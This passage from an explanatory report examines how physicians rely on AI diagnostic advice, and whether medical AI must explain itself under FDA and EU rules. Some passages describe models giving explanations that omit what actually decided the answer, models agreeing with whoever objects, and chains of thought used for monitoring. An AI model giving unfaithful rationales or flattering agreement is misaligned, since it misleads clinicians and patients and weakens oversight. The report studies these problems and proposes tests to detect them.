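Unlike the trial in Pakistan, this study had an unaided baseline, so it shows that bad advice made clinicians perform worse than they did on their own. The heatmap recovered only about 2 of the 11 points they lost. Jabbour expected participants to notice that the AI was relying on the wrong part of the image, and called it surprising that they didn't. The participants were answering an online survey and were younger than average, so clinicians with more experience or more at stake might have looked more carefully.

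A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier, but not why. If the bright patch is on bone, for example, a clinician has to notice this, infer that the classifier is responding to age, and discount its rating. Even with a good classifier, the benefit of a heatmap can be hard to detect. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, cited in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when an image explanation was added. The gain from adding the explanation was small enough to be chance.

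### Do written reasons work better?

Written reasons can state what a clinician would have to infer from a heatmap. To test whether the reasons help, researchers need to vary them while keeping the advice the same. This is difficult with a language model because asking it to reason can change its answer.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from an NEJM image quiz. A control group worked alone, and three other groups saw GPT-4's output in different formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those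 given little or no explanation.

But GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out the steps and 75% when it didn't, so better advice could account for some of the 7.2 points. The steps still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. When they instead kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the groups scored 94.0% with steps and 89.6% without, which was no longer a significant difference. They point out that this restriction removes the cases in which the advice mattered most.

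In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% without it. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. If the steps helped, they seem to have done so in some way other than exposing mistakes. But there were only four wrong diagnoses in one format and five in the other, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

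*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written reasons. Reasons raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could explain. Appropriate reliance improved by 2 to 4 points overall because most of the additional advice participants accepted was correct. According to the paper, this improvement should not be taken as a sign that people could tell good advice from bad.

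The clearest success comes from outside medicine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which covers logic and careful reading.

| What participants saw | Agreed with a right prediction | Recovered from a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% |
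| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and an LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The LLM's explanations improved both figures, as explanation A does in the invented example. Participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

The LSAT and medical results may differ because readers can check more of an LSAT explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a bad step in the explanation conflicts with something on the page. A medical explanation also draws on facts from outside the case, so a physician who has forgotten how the leg veins join won't find the flaw in the claim that a clot from the left leg travels to the left lung. If this account is right, written reasons would help most when the AI misreads the record, for example by citing an electromyogram that nobody performed. But the AI made that error in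 the ALS case, and the Pakistani physicians still did worse on average with suggestions of that kind, so a busy physician may not check a reason even when they could.

All of this assumes that the written reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Models' explanations often leave those reasons out, and then even a careful reader can't find the error by checking the explanation.

### When physicians ignore good advice

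Some of the best-known trials suggest that under-reliance is a problem, although over-reliance gets most of the attention. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without an LLM alongside their usual resources. Toma and Yusupov give the median scores as 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so physicians could have done much better by copying its answers.

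The physicians may have rejected good advice, or they may never have received it because, being new to the tool, they wrote worse prompts than the researchers did. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Training might help in either case, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work that found larger benefits when physicians were trained in AI or when developers built the model into the diagnostic process.

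Later trials were more favourable. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on a randomised trial in which physicians with access to an LLM did better on several patient care tasks and made safer decisions. They also spent longer on each case, which may account for some of the improvement. In a study described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 50 doctors watched actors describe chest pain and made their decisions, then saw recommendations based on ChatGPT. They were willing to change their minds, and their decisions improved.

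Physicians don't seem to mind when advice comes from a machine. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated advice from an AI as highly as advice from a human specialist. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed had written them. Equal acceptance isn't evidence of appropriate reliance, though it is reassuring if the advice was good. Physicians can usually question a specialist, who also has a reputation to lose.

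Kremer and colleagues' ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, software already certified as a diagnostic aid. The trial, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave complex rheumatology cases to 82 physicians at seven hospitals. The rate of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among physicians who used the software, and from 23.3% to 35.0% among those who used ordinary search tools. The software's users took 94 seconds per case instead of 206 and rated the quality of the support more highly, even though their accuracy improved no more than the search group's.

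Yesil Science's warning of "rapid, highly confident errors" is harsher than the results justify. The same accuracy in less than half the time is useful to a busy clinic, and the groups didn't differ in confidence. The doctors' high ratings of helpfulness are more concerning, because a hospital that chose its software by such ratings would be measuring the wrong thing.

Nearly all of these results come from written cases or simulations, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes alone which doctors had received the chatbot's help, to check whether doctors were adopting its assessments. They did little better than guessing, and call this "compelling evidence" that doctors hadn't simply adopted the model's content. The result does count against wholesale copying, but the notes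 would also look alike if the doctors ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments matched what they would have written anyway.

### Why clinicians and patients hesitate

In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried that an AI would be confidently wrong. A consultant surgeon explained that a junior doctor who makes a mistake usually shows it by forgetting to ask a question or sounding unsure. A wrong answer from an AI has no such signs, and a junior doctor may not feel able to challenge it.

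Most of the trainee general practitioners interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study, had seen models invent facts or references. Most also said that the decision remained theirs, and one insisted on never simply adopting an AI's answer. Only three recalled a case where an output had come close to swaying them. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which wrong advice affected even physicians with AI training and very experienced radiologists. People may not notice when a suggestion has influenced them, so interviews are better evidence of clinicians' concerns than of their behavior.

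Some trainees thought younger physicians were more at risk. The mammogram study supports this, but even its most experienced group lost 37 points when the suggestion was wrong.

Patients have even less to help them decide when to rely on AI. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment with members of the public, varied whether health advice appeared to come from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. It found that the source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should follow it. Whether the advice was intuitive affected its credibility about as much as the source did. Intuitiveness is a poor basis for relying on medical advice, since people can find correct advice surprising and mistake wrong advice for common sense.

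### Which remedies have worked?

One popular proposal is that physicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Bihorac cites a review in which W. Michael Brode recommends this and asks developers to build it into their software. Tests so far have not shown a clear benefit. In a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, average reasoning scores were 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI gradually became less reliable, and recording their own judgement first didn't make them more accurate overall.

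The trial with 70 physicians also showed a problem with how people follow this advice. When the AI had seen the physician's list of three diagnoses, its own answer included all three 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses only 3% of the time. A physician who tells the model what to expect may therefore get the same opinion back and mistake it for independent confirmation. This was an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, but it suggests that physicians who want a second opinion should write down their diagnosis and not show it to the model.

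In Spitzer and colleagues' study, showing radiologists several diagnoses appeared to encourage premature closure, although it would be expected to discourage it. When the top diagnosis on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was right. When they were shown a single diagnosis and it was wrong, they followed it only 25% to 31% of the time. The two formats had errors on different cases, so the wrong diagnoses in the lists may have been more tempting. Also, a ranked list with a reason for each entry mostly gives evidence for its entries. Setting out the evidence against the leading diagnosis might work better.

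Linking claims to sources has a larger and more worrying effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 pairs of physicians' answers to the same cases, one given with an LLM and one without. When the physician was wrong and the LLM right, the physician switched to the right answer 34% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When the physician was right and the LLM wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one.

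Physicians accepted wrong advice 8% of the time without a citation and 65% with one, a difference of 57 points, compared with 43 points for right advice. The study sorted the advice by whether it had a supporting citation, so the two sets may also have differed in other ways, such as how plausible the answers were. It is reasonable to give cited answers more weight if they are right more often, but a citation helps a physician catch an error only if the physician reads the source and checks that it supports the claim. These results suggest that many physicians treated a citation as proof.

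Flagging doubtful answers has produced the best result so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians each received six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six suggestions contained planted errors for both groups. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating for each suggestion. The ratings were averaged from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

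The two aids were shown together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The case-by-case light seems the more likely cause, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which suggestions to doubt. The light's success may also depend on the kind of error. People had planted these mistakes in ChatGPT's output, and other models could detect them. A mistake that all the models share, perhaps because they learned it from the same sources, would get a green light.

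A model's stated confidence is a weaker signal. In the LSAT experiment, adding a probability to the prediction reduced agreement with right predictions by 7.5 points and increased recovery from wrong ones by the same amount. Participants became more sceptical of predictions in general, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. That trade-off might be worthwhile where wrong advice is especially dangerous.

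### Do physicians lose skill?

A physician who relies on an AI for long enough might lose the ability to catch its mistakes. The most relevant experiment tested students, who may never acquire that ability. Bihorac describes a study by Fan and colleagues in which fourth-year medical students in China practised with an AI that gave answers on request, with one that only asked them to explain their reasoning, or with no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, each student tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of those who had started with only the questioning AI, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI.

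Students who used the AI that gave answers did no worse than students who had no AI, so the experiment doesn't show a loss of skill. It suggests that students learn more when they have to do the reasoning themselves with some help. The evidence is thin because it rests on a single case and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students who entered the study. It also provides little evidence about whether a physician with twenty years' experience would lose a skill after they stop practising it, which would take a much longer study to measure.

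## Must a medical AI explain itself, or is a tested record enough?

A tested record is a better reason to rely on a medical AI than the system's own explanation. People can measure a record, whereas a model's written reasons may omit whatever decided the answer. But a record covers only the version, task and kinds of patient tested. A physician treating a particular patient also needs something to check, such as the findings and guideline that support the advice. US rules already favour software that shows physicians the basis of its recommendations, while the EU's main duties for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028. Neither set of rules specifies a test of whether the displayed reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation.

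### The arguments for and against requiring explanations

One argument for explanation is that physicians owe patients the reasons for a treatment if the patients have to consent to it or are harmed by it. *Critique of impure reason* makes another argument, that a model's reasons help clinicians work out why its suggestion differs from an expert's. Both arguments assume that the system can provide its real reasons. The argument from consent also sets a higher standard for AI than for other treatments, since patients who agree to take a drug usually hear about its benefits, risks and alternatives but seldom about how it works.

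The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a stricter view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that where mistakes are serious, developers should build models that people can follow without a separate explanation. Rudin argued that such an explanation can't match a complicated model in every case, because if it did, we could use the explanation and throw the model away. Rudin also denied that models people can follow are usually less accurate, at least when the data are well-defined measurements such as age and blood pressure.

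Physicians already use tools of this kind. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg, 3 if an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, and 1.5 for a pulse above 100. Other items, such as recent immobilisation and cancer, add more. A total above 4 classes an embolism as "likely". If the woman with her leg in plaster has a pulse of 105, she scores at least 7.5. The sum is a faithful explanation of the result because adding the points is how the result is produced. The side of her chest pain isn't an item, so it can't have affected the total. But one of the largest items is the physician's judgement of which diagnosis is most likely, which the score doesn't explain.

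Nobody can rewrite a large language model as a sum like this, but a developer can limit what the model decides. One example is UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in December 2025. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes it as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". This design makes the decision easy to inspect, but it gives up much of what makes language models useful in diagnosis, their ability to weigh a patient history that no protocol anticipated.

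Others have argued that explanations can do harm. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam pointed out that clinicians use their own assumptions to fill in what a heatmap leaves unexplained. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic and colleagues objected that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first. Both groups recommended that hospitals and regulators focus on testing.

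Their argument doesn't transfer exactly to language models, because a chain of thought can help produce the answer, though it may still omit the deciding cause. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers stop treating chains of thought as sufficient explanations without further checks, but continue using them for communication and monitoring. That seems right, since a chain that sometimes reveals a mistake is useful even if finding no mistake in it doesn't prove there was none.

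In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London made the main case for relying on results. He argued that physicians often know that a treatment works before they know why, and that theories about why it works are often wrong. If so, physicians should care most about whether someone has carefully tested a system's accuracy for a particular use. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma added that people can have good reason to believe an opaque system's output if the system has passed suitable checks and has a history of success. They cautioned that a reliable output doesn't settle what a physician ought to do, which also depends on the patient's values.

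### Drugs, physicians and other black boxes

London's examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium, which steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder for reasons that are still uncertain.

A treatment with a convincing mechanism can also be harmful. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats often come before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already reduced. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. The explanation for using the drugs was plausible and partly correct, but it took a trial to show that they increased deaths.

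Still, a tested record is weaker evidence for a language model than for aspirin. Aspirin is always the same molecule, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and a model may change its answer when someone rewords the question. A hospital might also buy a chatbot because of its diagnostic scores and then let staff use it to plan treatment, though physicians wouldn't take a trial of aspirin for headaches as evidence that it cures infections. The history of drugs supports relying on something we don't understand, but only for tested uses.

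The other comparison is with physicians, who can't fully report their own thinking. Zohny argues in *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* that some AI systems now explain themselves more consistently than clinicians do. The example is AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and plans their care over several visits. It sets out its reasoning step by step and links its recommendations to published guidelines. In a blinded comparison using simulated patients, AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians. When asked which plan they would want for themselves or their family, reviewers chose AMIE's in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%.

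These results are evidence that AMIE wrote better plans, but not that it described its own reasoning accurately. Zohny accepts that AMIE may write some of its reasons after the fact, as people do, and suggests giving more weight to the guideline links. The links are useful because a physician can follow them without knowing how AMIE works. They justify the advice by giving grounds for thinking it is right, and those grounds can be sound even if AMIE didn't use them to produce it.

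The usual reply to the comparison is that physicians can answer questions, learn from their mistakes and face legal consequences. Each of these points has some merit.

A patient can ask a language model questions too, and it will answer at greater length than most doctors. But many models tend to agree with whoever is asking. If a patient objects to a diagnosis and the model withdraws it, she can't easily tell whether she has found an error or the model is just agreeing with her. A physician may also give way under pressure, but has examined the patient and usually remembers some of what led to the decision.

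A junior doctor who learns that clots from either leg can reach either lung will probably remember it, but correcting a chatbot in one conversation normally leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it may repeat the mistake to the next user. Once a developer fixes the error, every user benefits. More worryingly, a popular model's blind spot affects patients everywhere at once, not just one doctor's patients.

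Courts can hold a developer, a hospital or a physician responsible for how a medical AI was built or used. To establish who is responsible, investigators need to know which version was running, what information it received, what it advised and who acted on the advice. A stored log can supply all of this. An explanation might help show why the system failed, but a persuasive false one could mislead investigators.

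RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a proposal by Patel and Blumenthal to oversee clinical AI much as society oversees clinicians, through preparation, evaluation and lifelong supervision. Exams make sense for a system that no one can test on every possible question. But licensing exams work partly because we can expect a person who passes them to have common sense too, and that inference is weaker for software. GPT-4o, for example, did well on ordinary medical questions but raised concern about a brain bleed in a patient who had no brain.

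### What a tested record would contain

A useful record starts with trials done before the system affects any patient's care. It then needs results from the site that will use the system, checks after each update, and reports of any harm.

A safety record also needs to be large, because serious errors may be rare. Suppose a hospital tries a model on 300 patients and finds no dangerous mistakes. If the true rate of such mistakes is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. More generally, after n cases without a mistake,

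highest plausible rate ≈ 3/n

with 95% confidence. The 300 clean cases are therefore compatible with one dangerous mistake in every 100 patients. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 clean cases, and the developer might well have replaced the model before it got there.

Local results matter because performance can drop sharply at a new hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the system. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%), though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Explanations of individual alerts would not have revealed how many patients the system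 missed, because that required counting those who developed sepsis without an alert.

In August 2026, the FDA set out a possible version of such a record in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. The agency asks for views on how to test and monitor devices built on models that generate text or images. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the traditional method of testing a representative sample. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. This approach would apply to the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, and not just to the underlying model.

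Innolitics lists ten abilities that the benchmarks might cover. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, expressing uncertainty, gathering information without premature closure, and performing equally well for different groups of patients. A device would then need confirmation by one or more of five methods, from the least demanding to the most:

1. running it on past patients' records
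2. running it alongside normal care while hiding its output from staff
3. having actors play patients
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases
5. following patients in a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

Riskier devices would need stronger evidence. The risk would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would be low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would be high risk. Telling the user to "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the risk level.

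Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible standards of comparison: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters because a device could match the median practitioner in the US survey and still be bad at estimating probabilities.

The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a device on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. This is true, but monitoring catches these failures only after they have reached patients, and only if someone is checking for them. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that gaps remain in how devices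 are monitored once in use.

Updates are especially difficult to manage because the company that makes a device often doesn't control the language model inside it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to changes to the model, for example through contracts or technical controls. A sensible minimum would be to repeat the original tests after every change and let hospitals keep the old version until the results are known.

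The record also needs reports of harm, because they reveal problems too rare or unexpected for a trial to detect. Doctors had used aspirin for some eighty years before studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Doctors then stopped giving aspirin to most children without waiting for an explanation of the link.

### Evidence from working clinics

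The best-known test of a language model in routine care took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda's earlier software used decision trees to remind clinicians about common conditions, but it couldn't handle the variety of problems they saw. Its replacement, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the record during a visit and alerts the clinician to possible mistakes. The designers' main difficulty was getting it to intervene at important moments without producing so many alerts that clinicians ignored them.

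*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed visits for errors and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This is much stronger evidence than a score on written cases, because the patients were real and the clinicians were doing their normal jobs. But OpenAI helped run the study, and the tool was built on its model. The reviewers worked from the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult also flagged poor documentation, so some of the improvement could be better notes instead of better care. The study didn't establish that patients recovered better. It also can't settle the debate about explanation, because clinicians received the alerts and the accompanying comments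 together.

The chatbot trial in which researchers couldn't tell from the notes which doctors had received help also took place in real clinics. It randomly assigned 2,069 patients in China, some of whom talked to the chatbot before seeing a specialist. Their consultations were about 29% shorter than those of patients who hadn't used it, and the specialists rated the coordination of care more highly. Shorter visits help in a crowded hospital, but they don't show that the diagnoses were more accurate.

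We have to turn to image classifiers for a large trial that measured missed disease. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, a classifier scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and most low-risk images went to a single radiologist. Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that screening missed.

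| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI screening wasn't appreciably worse, and it did. An earlier analysis found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The classifier gave no reasons for its scores. MASAI therefore supports London's position about as well as any trial could, though it concerns one narrow task in one country's screening programme. No language model has a comparable record for general diagnosis.

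### The US test: can a physician review the basis?

US law doesn't require every medical AI to explain itself. Instead, it exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if physicians can check its recommendations for themselves. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
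2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision by offering recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for them, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance last revised on 29 January. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients and the information the software needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the software. For each patient, the output should include the relevant findings and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

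Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, gives the example of software that reads a mammogram report and suggests follow-up. Its developer discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It still fails the guidance's test, partly because the physician can't see which information it took from the record or which "key variables" influenced its advice. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient meets their criteria and points out missing data.

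Software for urgent decisions can't be exempt from FDA oversight however well it explains itself, because a physician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it expects to grow under time pressure. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few ordinary measurements. It can be exempt, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours. So a program that suggested pulmonary embolism for the breathless woman would probably count as a device, while one that suggested gout for a man with a recurrently swollen knee might not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", which leaves the boundary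 vague.

Software that makes recommendations to patients can't use this exemption, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk products.

The two sides of the debate roughly correspond to two routes to market. A developer can let physicians check the advice and avoid FDA review, or submit evidence that the device meets the FDA's requirements for safety and effectiveness. Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could take months or years. Comments on the August paper closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, with conflicting advice.

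### The EU's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act addresses this more directly by imposing duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic software because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, so the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or ignore the output.

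These duties were due to take effect from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The amendments are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. ComplexDiscovery lists medical devices in the second group. Their 2028 date may not be final, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate reform that would stop most of these duties from applying to them directly.

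EU device law still requires clinical evidence. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that this duty was not postponed. A patient using a medical chatbot therefore has a right to know that it is a chatbot, but this disclosure does not explain why the chatbot gave its advice.

Article 86 gives people a narrow right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rest on a system from the Act's stand-alone list, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare but not ordinary diagnostic devices. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in a later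 chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Would a plausible but unfaithful rationale pass?

In the US, the answer depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for a recommendation, a rationale written after the fact could be enough. A physician can compare the stated findings with the record, read the guideline and decide whether the advice follows, regardless of how the model produced it.

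If "basis" means what actually produced the recommendation, an unfaithful rationale should fail. The FDA's wording partly supports this reading, since the agency wants developers to identify the inputs and not omit material information. Suppose an old note wrongly says that the man with the swollen knee has rheumatoid arthritis, and the model adopts that diagnosis but justifies it using only his symptoms. The physician has then reviewed a basis for the recommendation, but doesn't know that the diagnosis came from the note.

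The guidance doesn't include any experiment that would detect this. It suggests that some developers may need usability testing, which could show that physicians understand a rationale but not that the rationale reflects how the model reached its answer. Exempt software also doesn't go through FDA review before sale, so the developer normally decides whether it qualifies for the exemption. A fluent rationale could therefore help a product avoid the testing that would reveal its mistakes.

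The AI Act leaves a similar gap. A rationale that hides the influence of an old note makes the output harder to interpret and oversee, which is in tension with Articles 13 and 14, but neither article says how to check for one. Data protection law comes closer to filling the gap. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. An invented rationale could hardly meet that requirement. But the right concerns automated decisions, so it usually won't apply when a physician genuinely reviews the advice.

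Regulators could close the gap without waiting for a full account of how language models work. Developers could plant a false diagnosis in a set of test records, then report how often it changed the model's advice and how often the model's rationale mentioned it. None of the ten abilities in the FDA's paper covers such a test. The EU could include one in its technical standards, since the Parliament gives the need for those standards as a reason for the delay.
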